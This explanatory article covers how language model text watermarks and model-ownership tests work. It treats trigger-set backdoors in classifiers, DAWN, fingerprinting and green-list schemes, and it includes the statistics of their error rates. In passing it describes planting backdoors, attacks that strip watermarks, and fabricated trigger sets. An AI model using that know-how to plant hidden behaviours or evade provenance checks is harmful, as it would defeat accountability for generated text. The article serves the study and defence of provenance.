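# Watermarks in language model text: how they are tested, and why a test with one correct answer per input fails

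## How a language model picks words, and what a watermark test is

A watermark in a language model is a hidden pattern that a developer plants so that someone who knows the secret behind it can later test where a text or a copy of the model came from. Readers of the model's text see nothing unusual, and finding the watermark takes a calculation.

People want such a test for two reasons. A newspaper or a regulator may have a text and want to know whether a particular company's model wrote it. This requires a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choices of generated text. The detector needs the text and a key, the secret number that fixes the pattern, but not the model. A developer may instead suspect that someone else's service is running a copy of its model. To check, it needs a model watermark, which it plants in the model's behaviour and later tests by sending queries to the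 suspect model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024. The chief executive of the AI company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, which an employee of a partner firm had leaked.

Text watermarks have recently moved from research into products. Google was already marking the text of its Gemini assistant when Dathathri, See and colleagues described its method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). In 2026, Anthropic began marking the text of its Claude models, and OpenAI announced watermarks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union. Both companies give the EU AI Act as the reason, Anthropic in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) and OpenAI in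 *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), they had until December 2, 2026 to make their older models comply.

### Drawing one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In English, 200 tokens come to roughly 150 words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

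p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)/T)

Here ℓ(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. The program that runs the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end.

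Anthropic gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The weather today was cold and…". A model would almost never continue it with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both strong candidates, and a reader would hardly care which one appears. Suppose for simplicity that each has a probability of one half and every other token has none. A random number then determines which word the model writes, and over many repetitions each word appears about half the time. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" is right. If the model gives it a probability of 1, the random draw always selects it.

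Entropy measures the difference between these two cases. It is a number for how much free choice a next-token distribution leaves:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

For "overcast" and "grey", each word contributes ½ × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for one toss of a fair coin. For "Mathematica", the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. Many papers on watermarks use the natural logarithm, which changes the first value to 0.69 and leaves the second at 0.

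The temperature changes the entropy by widening or narrowing the gaps between scores. It has no effect on a tie, because equal scores stay equal when divided by the same number. But if "grey" leads "overcast" by one point, a temperature of 1 gives "grey" a probability of 73% and an entropy of 0.84 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "grey" rises to 88% and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. At a temperature of 2, the probability falls to 62% and the entropy rises to 0.96 bits, close to the 1 bit of a tie. Developers often use two further settings, top-k and top-p, which remove the least likely words before the draw.

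Entropy also depends on the prompt and the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

Text watermarks act on this random draw. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) divides any such scheme into two parts: a sampling procedure that uses a secret key to adjust how the next token is chosen, and a detection procedure that takes the finished text and the same key and returns a yes or a no. When "overcast" and "grey" are about equally likely, the key can decide between them without making the text worse for the reader. After "Principia", one continuation is so likely that the key has no choice to influence. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *TextSeal*, a paper on a watermark developed at Meta, that for one family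 of schemes the expected strength of the signal has a lower bound that rises with the entropy of the text.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six of the company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

### Testing a text for a mark

A single word cannot show that a text carries a watermark, because an unmarked model or a person might also have written "grey". The tester therefore combines the evidence from many words in a statistical hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the text has no watermark, computes a score that a watermark would raise, and works out how often an unmarked text would score at least that high by chance. If this would happen very rarely, the tester rejects the assumption and reports a watermark.

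*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. At each position, the key selects half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the marked model chooses green tokens more often than it otherwise would. The score is the number of green tokens in the text. A detector finds 65 green tokens among 100, where about 50 would be expected by chance. The probability of getting 65 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0018. This is the p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the text tested.

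Human writing is not random like coin tosses, so the comparison needs justification. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) points out that "not watermarked" covers everything people write as well as the output of every unmarked model, and nobody has a formula for how people write. Watermark tests avoid this problem by taking their randomness from the key rather than the writer. The key determines which tokens are green independently of the writer, so someone who does not know the key cannot favour the green list, however predictable their prose is. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) adopts the working hypothesis that human-written words are independent of the key's pseudorandom numbers. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) starts from the same independence and looks for tests that limit false alarms in the worst case, whatever the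 statistics of the human text.

I would be a mistake to treat the independence as exact.

In most schemes, the key and the previous few tokens, called the seeding window, determine the pattern at the next token. A phrase that occurs ten times in a text therefore gives the same result ten times, and a detector that counts all ten treats one chance result as ten independent ones. Fernandez and colleagues count each repeated stretch only once. Even then, some phrases are so common that an unlucky key can make unmarked texts generally score too high or too low. So they tried 50 candidate keys on unmarked texts, kept the one that worked best for each setup, and checked the false alarms on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

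A tester needs a threshold to turn a p-value into a decision. A tester willing to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake would flag any 100-token text with 63 or more green tokens, including the one with 65. A tester who tolerates only 0.1% would require at least 66 and would not flag that text. A test's false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags, and its detection rate is the share of marked texts it flags. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%.

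The length of the text has a large effect on the detection rate. Suppose a mark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, and the tester accepts a false positive rate of at most 1%:

| Tokens in the text | Green tokens expected without a mark | Green tokens needed to flag the text | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 63 | about 31% |
| 200 | 100 | 117 | about 69% |
| 400 | 200 | 224 | about 95% |

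The mark is equally strong in all three rows, but luck averages out over a longer text, so the tester can set the threshold closer to one half. OpenAI's figures for its own watermark also show better detection in longer texts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates were substantially lower on subjects such as mathematics, which leave less freedom in the choice of words.

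A p-value describes how unmarked texts score on the test, so a p-value of 0.0018 does not mean there is a 99.82% chance that the model wrote the text. Working out the probability that this text is marked also requires knowing how well the test detects marked texts and how common they are among the texts being tested.

### Detectors that look for style

Commercial AI-text detectors such as Pangram work without a key. They look for phrasing that is common in model output and rare in human writing. Anthropic's examples are frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. Some of these detectors compute statistical features of the text, and others are classifiers trained on human and machine writing. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes style detectors, which estimate whether a text resembles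 model output, from watermark detectors, which look for a deliberately embedded signal.

Style detectors have a clear advantage over watermark tests because they need no cooperation from the company that built the model. They can flag text from a model that has no watermark, whereas a watermark test detects only the scheme and key it was built for. Anthropic says explicitly that its key cannot confirm that a person wrote a text or reveal that another company's model did.

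Their error rates are harder to measure. A style detector uses no secret random numbers, so the coin-toss comparison does not apply. Its developers have to estimate the false positive rate from samples of human writing, and the estimate may be wrong for writers unlike those in the samples. Dathathri and colleagues report that such detectors do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on and may wrongly flag text by non-native speakers more often. They also expect the differences in style between human and model text to shrink as models improve, which would force developers to keep retraining their detectors.

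Style is of little help to a developer who suspects that someone has copied its model, because a detector that separates machine-written text from human writing would flag both a copy and an independently built model. A model watermark instead relies on behaviour that an independently built model would not be expected to show. The developer trains its model to give planted answers to a set of secret inputs, known as the trigger set, and later sends those inputs to the suspect model to check for the same answers.

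## The ownership test for classifiers: one planted label per input

Researchers developed the trigger-set ownership test for classifiers, models that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. A typical classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes such as "cat", "airplane" and "automobile". A person can usually tell which label is right, so a developer measures accuracy by counting right answers. The ownership test counts how often the model returns the wrong labels that the developer deliberately trained it to give for certain inputs.

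### Planting the labels

The developer chooses trigger inputs, perhaps 100 images, and assigns each a planted label. *Creating an Unremovable Watermark to Protect Intellectual Property*, a note from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, gives the example of labelling a picture of a cat "dog". The developer then mixes the triggers into the ordinary training data and trains the model until it returns the planted labels on the triggers and correct labels elsewhere. To run the match test on a suspicious service, the developer sends it the secret triggers, as any customer might send images, and counts how many planted labels come back. If the share of matches reaches a threshold, the developer concludes that the service is running a copy.

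The method works because a large neural network has far more adjustable parameters than its task requires, so it can memorise a few arbitrary exceptions without getting worse at everything else. Security researchers already knew this as a weakness: an attacker can train in a backdoor, a secret set of inputs on which the model misbehaves. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used the backdoor as a mark of ownership. They collected 100 abstract images and drew a label for each at random; one swirl of colour became an "automobile". During training they added two trigger images to every batch of ordinary ones. They compared the resulting models with unmarked ones on three datasets:

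| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy on ordinary images, unmarked / marked | Triggers matched by the unmarked model | Triggers matched by the marked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.4% / 93.8% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.0% / 73.7% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.6% / 66.5% | 0% | 100% |

The mark barely reduced accuracy, and the unmarked models matched the planted labels about as often as random guessing would. But three unmarked models are far too few to establish a false positive rate of one in a billion, so the test relies on a calculation for that rate.

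Molloy, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2018) tested a similar method in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*. They tried three kinds of trigger: ordinary training images with added content such as a logo or some text, images with added noise, and images from an unrelated task. They verified ownership of every marked model they tested on two image datasets. IBM's patent on the method, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, adds a control in which the owner also sends the image without the secret trigger and checks that the model returns the true label. The patent describes verification with as little as one query, which is weak evidence if an unmarked model guesses at random among ten labels. The control helps because an unmarked model that recognises a car should usually still recognise it with a small logo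 in the corner.

### Marking a copy that someone else trains

Someone can copy a classifier without stealing its file by sending many images to the owner's prediction service, recording the answers and training their own model on them. This is called model extraction. The images they send will never include the secret triggers, so their copy does not learn the planted labels. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* pointed out that IBM's method has this gap.

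Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) addressed it in *DAWN* by planting wrong labels in the service's answers. Their program computes a keyed hash of each incoming image, a 256-bit number that is always the same for the same image but looks random to anyone without the secret key. If the first half of the number falls below a cutoff, the service returns a wrong label. The second half determines which wrong label, by fixing how the program shuffles the probabilities among the most likely classes. The owner records the wrong answers each customer received. A copy trained on the service's answers learns the wrong ones too, so the owner can use the recorded inputs and wrong labels, called the trigger set, to identify both the copy and the customer who trained it.

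Honest customers also receive deliberately wrong answers. In the six models that Szyller and colleagues tested, the share of such answers was always below 0.5%, and for a model with 256 classes it was 0.027%. That hardly changes the average accuracy, but it may still matter to a customer whose only medical scan is mislabeled. When the researchers ran two known extraction attacks against the protected models, the copies reproduced between 71% and 100% of the planted labels.

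### The chance of passing by luck

Suppose that a classifier has m classes and that an unmarked model matches each planted label with probability 1/m. For n triggers, the probability of at least k matches is then

P(at least k matches) = Σ C(n, i) (1/m)^i (1 − 1/m)^(n−i)

The sum runs from i = k to i = n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n. Statisticians call the sum a binomial tail. The calculation is the same as for 65 green tokens in 100, with an m-sided die in place of the coin.

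With 50 triggers and a requirement that half of them match, the number of classes makes an enormous difference:

| Classes | Matches expected by luck | Chance of at least 25 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 12.5 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | 5 | about 1 in 10^12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | about 1 in 10^36 |

For a two-class model, such as a spam filter, the threshold equals the number of matches expected by chance, so most unmarked models pass the test. The owner can fix this by requiring 45 matches, which an unmarked model reaches about twice in a billion tests. But then a real copy that has lost six of its 50 planted labels goes undetected.

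Copies lose some planted labels, especially when someone trains them further. Adi and colleagues retrained their marked CIFAR-10 model on a different image collection, and it still matched 72% of the triggers. Their ImageNet model, retrained on CIFAR-10, matched only 24%. It would fail a test that requires half the triggers to match, yet with 1,000 classes, the probability of matching 24 of 100 triggers by chance is less than 1 in 10^49. The threshold should therefore depend on the number of classes. Szyller and colleagues calculate that with 256 classes and 70 triggers, an owner could tolerate 80% errors and still keep the probability of a chance pass below 1 in 2^64.

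A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because a suspect that fails the match test may be an independent model or a copy whose watermark somebody has removed. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, including the ones described here. None withstood every removal attack, and combining attacks removed all the marks while keeping the models accurate.

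The owner must also allow for the number of tests. DAWN gives each customer a separate trigger set, so if a service has a million customers, a model that was not stolen has a million chances to match one of the sets. Szyller and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among the tests. To keep the overall chance of a false accusation below 1 in 2^64, they need the chance for each test to be below about 5 in 10^26. If half the labels must match, this takes 109 triggers for a model with 10 classes, 47 for one with 43 classes and 27 for one with 256.

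### Assumptions behind the calculation

These tiny probabilities depend on five assumptions, which are reasonable for an image classifier but mostly fail for a model that writes text:

- Exactly one answer is right. Adi and colleagues posit a "ground-truth function" that assigns labels as a person would. An accurate, independently built model returns the right label on an ordinary image and so has little occasion to return the planted one. For abstract images, which have no right label, they assume that an unmarked model picks at random.
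- The number of possible answers is known. Without m there is no 1/m. If a thief retrains the model for a new set of classes, the planted labels may even disappear from its list of outputs. Adi and colleagues expected their test to break in that case, so they saved the model's original output layer and put it back for the test. An owner who can only send queries to a service cannot do that.
- The planted answer is recognisably wrong. If it were right, a match would show only that the suspect model is accurate. Adi and colleagues' procedure rejects any trigger set that contains a correct planted label. In DAWN, a judge runs the owner's model and checks that its normal answer differs from the planted one on every trigger.
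- The same input returns the same answer. If answers varied, an accuser could repeat a query until the planted label appeared. Ten random tries at a ten-class trigger would produce it 65% of the time.
- The outcomes on different triggers are independent. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) includes a scheme in which all 200 triggers carry the label "airplane". An unmarked model that happened to call every unfamiliar image an airplane would match all 200. If an unmarked model put all its triggers into one randomly chosen class out of ten, its chance of passing would be 1 in 10, however many triggers the owner used.

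Adi and colleagues drew a separate random label for each trigger, which makes matches with an unmarked model's answers largely independent. The draw had no influence on how that model was trained, so whatever its habits, each label has its own 1/m chance of matching the model's answer. The randomness comes from the owner's secret, as it comes from the key in a text watermark.

Szyller and colleagues adopt 1/m "for simplicity", but it is still an approximation and can make the test too cautious. An independent ten-class model that is right on 93% of ordinary images errs on 7%. If the planted labels are random wrong ones, only about one error in nine will match, so the match rate is below 1% instead of the assumed 10%.

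An independent model may match DAWN's planted labels more often than random guessing would, because the labels come from classes the owner's model already rated as likely. For a blurry automobile, the planted label might be "truck", which is also the mistake an independent model would be most likely to make. In the 256-class case, 14 of the 27 triggers must match, and at a match rate of 1/256 the chance of that is about 4 in 10^27. If the true rate were 10%, an illustrative figure, the chance would be about 6 in 100 million. Across a million trigger sets, an innocent model would then have a more than 5% chance of matching at least one. An owner could check this by measuring how often independently built models match the planted labels.

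### An accuser who picks the triggers

A low probability of matching by chance does not protect a suspect if the accuser chooses the triggers after seeing the suspect's answers. Szyller and colleagues warn that someone with access to two independent models can look for inputs on which they disagree, then present the suspect model's answers as planted labels. Two classifiers that are each right on 94% of 10,000 test images could easily disagree on several hundred of them. The accuser needs only 50, and the suspect would match them all.

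The remedy is to make the accuser commit to the trigger set in advance. In a cryptographic commitment, the owner publishes a short code computed from the triggers and labels, which reveals neither but prevents the owner from changing them later. Adi and colleagues require publication before the test and suggest a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain, so that nobody can make up a trigger set after seeing a model. Once the owner reveals the triggers, the suspect can retrain its model to answer them correctly, so the owner needs either several trigger sets or a protocol that proves the match without revealing the inputs.

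Szyller and colleagues add a trusted judge, who receives the triggers in confidence, compares them with the published code and queries the suspect model. The judge also checks that the owner registered its model before the trigger set, and a suspect can clear itself by showing that it registered its model before the owner did. These checks don't protect a company that built its model independently but later than the accuser. The accuser could wait for the rival's launch, collect disagreements between the two models, register them as a new trigger set and still pass the date checks. To prevent this, the judge must also confirm that the accuser registered the trigger set before gaining access to the suspect model.

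## Why the match test fails when many answers are valid

A classifier shown a picture of a cat has one correct label to return, but a language model asked why leaves change colour in autumn has thousands of acceptable answers and may give a different one each time. An owner can still run the match test, using secret prompts in place of images and whole answers in place of labels. But the assumptions behind the classifier calculation no longer hold, and the test can give both false positives and false negatives.

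### How a marked model misses its own planted answer

Suppose the owner plants an answer of 30 tokens, roughly 22 words. Training raises the probability of each planted token to 0.8, provided the model has written all the earlier ones. That is a strong preference at a point where several words would do. But to return the whole answer, the model has to draw the planted token 30 times in a row:

0.8^30 ≈ 0.0012

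If a model produces each token of a planted 30-token answer with probability 0.8, it returns the whole answer about once in 800 tries. If the owner has planted 100 such answers and sends each prompt once, there is an 88% chance that the suspect model returns none of them, even if it is an unaltered copy. A classifier that returned each planted label with probability 0.8 would match about 80 out of 100. For a model to return a 30-token answer half the time, each token needs a probability of about 0.977.

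The owner could ask each question many times. Researchers who study memorisation, meaning a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data, have worked out how many tries this takes. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, write p_z for the probability of producing the exact target in one try. To produce it at least once with probability p, the number of tries n must satisfy

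n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

It takes 2,419 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the planted answer above, so testing 100 prompts would take about 240,000 queries. A single match might be worth the effort. If an unmarked model gave each of the 30 tokens a probability of one half, it would write that exact answer about once in a billion tries. Repeated queries can therefore expose an unaltered copy, although the probability of one half is a guess about other people's models.

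Repeating the test does not help if the copy rewords its answers. Someone may have fine-tuned the copy to be briefer, or may pass its output through a second model before customers see it. "Leaves turn yellow because the green pigment breaks down" and "The green pigment breaks down, so leaves turn yellow" have the same meaning, but if the match test expects the first, the second counts as a miss.

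### A chance rate that nobody can calculate

An unmarked classifier with m possible labels matches a planted label about once in m tries. Text answers don't come from a fixed list. An answer with ten places where either of two words would work has 1,024 versions, but these aren't equally likely, because models use some words more often than others. The count also leaves out answers that are structured differently.

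To catch reworded answers, the owner has to accept a looser match. The owner can count shared words, allow a limited distance from the target, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does for near-copies of training text, or set a threshold on a similarity score. *iSeal* (2025) uses a threshold, and a judge declares a model stolen if its output is similar enough to the expected text. All of these methods also make the test more likely to wrongly flag innocent models, since two good answers to the same question naturally share words and meaning. The owner has to test unmarked models to find out how often this happens.

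*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) watermarks models that specialise in medicine, finance or law. These models represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method replaces the embeddings of a few rare trigger words with altered copies of the embeddings of common terms from the field, so that the model treats each trigger almost as if it were the common term. To test a suspect model, *VertMark* sends it pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they use the trigger or the common term, and compares the two answers.

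They call exact string matching "not feasible" here, because random sampling rarely produces identical answers even to similar prompts. Instead, a separate model scores how close the two answers are in meaning, and the pair passes if the score exceeds a threshold. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold where it best separated marked from unmarked examples. These are their results for text generation:

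| Model and task | Pairs that pass, marked model | Pairs that pass, unmarked model |
|---|---|---|
| BioGPT, medical questions | 85.0% | 5.0% |
| BioGPT, medical document analysis | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| FinMA, financial questions | 91.0% | 7.7% |
| FinMA, stock prediction | 93.0% | 12.7% |
| SaulLM, legal questions | 92.0% | 3.4% |
| SaulLM, legal causal reasoning | 86.3% | 8.5% |

On three newer models built on Qwen, the false positive rates ranged from 13.6% to 21.9%. In the two BioGPT rows, the rate for the same unmarked model more than quadrupled when the task changed, an increase no formula would have predicted.

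These numbers do not mean that VertMark fails. They are rates for single pairs, and an owner would test many. Suppose the owner sends 100 pairs and requires 50 to pass. If the pairs are independent, the chance that an innocent model passes depends heavily on its rate for a single pair:

| Chance that one pair passes | Chance that at least 50 of 100 pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 10^37 |
| 21.8% | about 5 in 10 billion |
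| 40% | about 3% |
| 50% | about 54% |

Cheng and colleagues measured the first two rates, and the other two are hypothetical. A rival's model could plausibly have a higher rate than those they measured. Their unmarked models were the originals of the marked ones, whereas an independently built model might be less sensitive to any single word, and would then give similar answers to both prompts without any watermark. The pairs are also not fully independent, since by default they share only eight trigger words.

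*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) warns that different models may also agree on some test prompts because they were trained on the same text or have similar designs.

The suspect model's temperature can also affect the result. BioGPT normally picks the most likely token every time, and in that mode 85% of the marked model's pairs passed. When Cheng and colleagues switched it to random sampling, the share fell to 65% at a temperature of 0.2 and 60.5% at 0.7, so most of the drop came from turning sampling on. The other two models already used sampling, and neither declined steadily. FinMA stayed between 90% and 93%, and SaulLM between 85% and 92%. The experiment covered only marked models, so it doesn't show how temperature affects the false positive rate.

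In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 41 models at nine settings and measured the distance between the answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved its answers by 0.975 on average, compared with 0.943 for replacing it with another model from the same family. Both values are near the top of the scale, but the effect of temperature was also larger on a second distance measure. A threshold that works at one temperature may therefore reject a true copy running at another.

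Hu and colleagues deal with this by storing reference answers from each known model at several settings and choosing the model whose answers are closest to the suspect's. With four answers to each of 20 prompts, their method picked the right model out of 115 in 81% of cases. But the suspect was always one of the 115, so the 81% doesn't measure how often a model with no stored answers would be mistaken for a copy, and an ownership dispute may involve such a model.

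### Unusual answers that are not errors

In the classifier test, "dog" is good evidence because the picture shows a cat. Suppose instead that the secret prompt asks for a name for a grey kitten, and the planted answer is "Pewter". That name is unusual but good, so an independent model might also suggest it. If it does so 2% of the time, an accuser who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing "Pewter" at least once.

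One of the classifier safeguards also stops working. In the scheme of Szyller and colleagues, the judge runs the owner's model and confirms that its normal answer differs from the planted one. A language model would pass this check almost every time, because even its normal answers to the same prompt differ from one run to the next. Passing is therefore no longer evidence that an independent model would avoid the planted answer.

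The owner could instead plant nonsense, such as a sentence about lighthouses in reply to the question about the kitten. A match would then be strong evidence again, because the planted answer would be recognisably wrong.

### A low score with a different cause

A watermark test can give a poor result on a text-generating model for reasons other than the variety of valid answers. In *Beyond Dataset Watermarking*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared watermarks for models that describe computer code in English. An earlier method, CoProtector, adds trigger words to some of the code in the training data and the word "watermelon" to the matching descriptions. Their own method, ModMark, alters the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that it turns a made-up trigger word into a token they chose.

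A test succeeded when the planted feature appeared in the description of the code with the trigger but not in the description of the same code without it. CoProtector succeeded in only 19.3% of tests on Ruby code, even with 20% of the training examples marked. ModMark succeeded in 100% of tests on all six programming languages, with no false positives.

The 19.3% for Ruby is only weak support for the argument against matching, because CoProtector needed to produce just the word "watermelon", not a whole description, and any number of valid sentences could have contained that word. A more likely cause is a shortage of examples. Ruby had 24,927 training examples, compared with 164,923 for Java, where CoProtector reached 94%. JavaScript had the second-smallest set, and its success rate fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when Zhang and colleagues marked 5% of the examples instead of 20%. The number of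 examples doesn't fully explain the results, since PHP had 241,241 and reached only 71%. Still, the Ruby figure shows that CoProtector had trouble planting the mark in the first place.

ModMark's 100% is more informative because it shows that a trigger test can work on generated text if the tester looks for one planted feature and ignores the rest of the answer. The result depends on the suspect using the altered tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a thief could not easily rebuild the tokenizer without harming the model, but they did not run that attack.

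### Setting the temperature to zero

An obvious reply is that the tester should remove the randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In the 30-token example, the planted token has a probability of 0.8 at every step and is always the most likely, so the full answer comes back every time. If a single rival token holds the remaining 0.2, the softmax formula gives these chances at other temperatures:

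| Temperature | Probability of each planted token | Chance of the full 30-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.12% |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.004% |

The reply is therefore correct for an unaltered copy whose settings the tester controls, for example when the tester has the model's file. On someone else's service, the operator controls the temperature and can ignore the customer's setting. Some legitimate services have removed the option. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and OpenRouter documents the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

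Even at temperature zero, a service may give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many other customers' requests the machine is processing at the same time. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and received 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, though, so a 30-token planted answer would still have passed the match test. The problem is bigger for models that write out long reasoning before they reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that small rounding differences in their early tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning.

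Fine-tuning is a bigger obstacle. Greedy decoding misses the planted answer if fine-tuning has changed the most likely token at even one of the 30 positions. If each position has an independent 5% chance of changing, greedy decoding reproduces only 21% of the planted answers.

Hayes and colleagues give an example in which greedy decoding does worse than random sampling. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, so the model chose another and the text diverged from the original. When sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 1, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the full 50-token continuation, or about one in six. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained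 beam search* (2026) likewise finds that greedy decoding systematically undercounts what a model can reproduce. A tester who uses only greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) could therefore miss a planted answer that a few random samples would reveal.

### Training the answer until it is almost certain

The owner might instead train the model harder. If each planted token reaches a probability of 0.999, the model reproduces a 30-token answer 97% of the time at a temperature of 1. Shorter answers are easier to reproduce, and several published methods use them. *FPEdit* (2025) requires only that the response begin with the planted text. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses the same rule and averages over 50 replies to each secret prompt, but at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a match much more likely. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), raising the temperature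 damaged the model's general usefulness faster than it damaged the planted replies.

These methods succeed because training has removed nearly all the entropy from the answers to the secret prompts, so the planted reply follows its prompt much as "Mathematica" follows "Principia". *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) instead recreates the classifier's situation with prompts that ask for an answer from a fixed set. The owner counts a hit only when the suspect gives the recorded target, which differs from the model's ordinary answer.

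The argument therefore rules out only tests that count exact matches with a planted answer when many other answers are still likely. Owners can still use secret triggers if they make one reply nearly certain or score something smaller than the whole reply.

### Scoring many small choices

Suppose the owner plants 30 separate preferences, each between two words that an unmarked model would use equally often. The marked model makes each planted choice with probability 0.8, as before. It still makes all 30 only about once in 800 tries, but it makes at least 24 of them 61% of the time, compared with 0.07% for an unmarked model. Partial agreement now counts as evidence, because we know how often an unmarked model would reach it by chance.

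The owner can combine this kind of scoring with triggers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, the tester sends each secret prompt several times and records which of two chosen tokens begins the reply more often. Each prompt contributes one small result, which depends only on the first token of each reply.

He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, watermarked word choices instead of using fixed triggers. They wanted to catch people who copy a translation, summarisation or captioning service by training a model on its answers, and they considered a finite trigger set too sparse for generated text. Their program looks for certain common words in every answer and uses a secret hash function to decide whether to keep each one or replace it with a synonym or with its British or American spelling. A model trained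 on the answers learns the same word choices.

If a word has M substitutes, He and colleagues assume that an unmarked model uses the planted version with probability 1/(M + 1). This probability plays the same role as the classifier's 1/m, and the binomial tail again gives a p-value. In their translation tests, the planted spelling appeared every time and the planted synonym 87% of the time when each word had one substitute. Both p-values were below 1 in 10,000, compared with above 0.1 without a watermark. Translation quality fell slightly on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 29.8 for spellings and to 30.2 for synonyms.

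The calculation is too optimistic when the same words recur. The hash function always gives the same result for the same word, so if the planted spelling is "colour" and the word appears 50 times, an innocent model that writes British English will match it all 50 times. The fixed choices are also easy to notice, since a customer may wonder why a service always writes "colour" but "favorite". Changing the favoured words from one position to the next reduces both problems.

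## Green lists: favouring some words and counting them

The lexical watermark that He, Xu and colleagues built favoured the same words in every context. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme that picks a new set of favoured words for every token. It might favour "grey" after "cold and" but not after "the sky was". According to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), most detection methods still use this framework or a similar one.

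### Writing with a green list

To write one token, the program goes through five steps:

1. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, as it would without a watermark.
2. The program puts the key and the seeding window (the last few tokens) through a hash function.
3. A random number generator that starts from this result shuffles the vocabulary. A share γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on the green list and the rest go on the red list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and γ = 0.25, the green list has 12,500 tokens.
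4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token.
5. The softmax turns the new scores into probabilities, and the program draws the token from them.

Suppose the unmarked model gives token v the probability p(v), and all the green tokens together the probability G. At a temperature of 1, the new probability of a green token is

q(v) = e^δ p(v) / (1 + (e^δ − 1) G)

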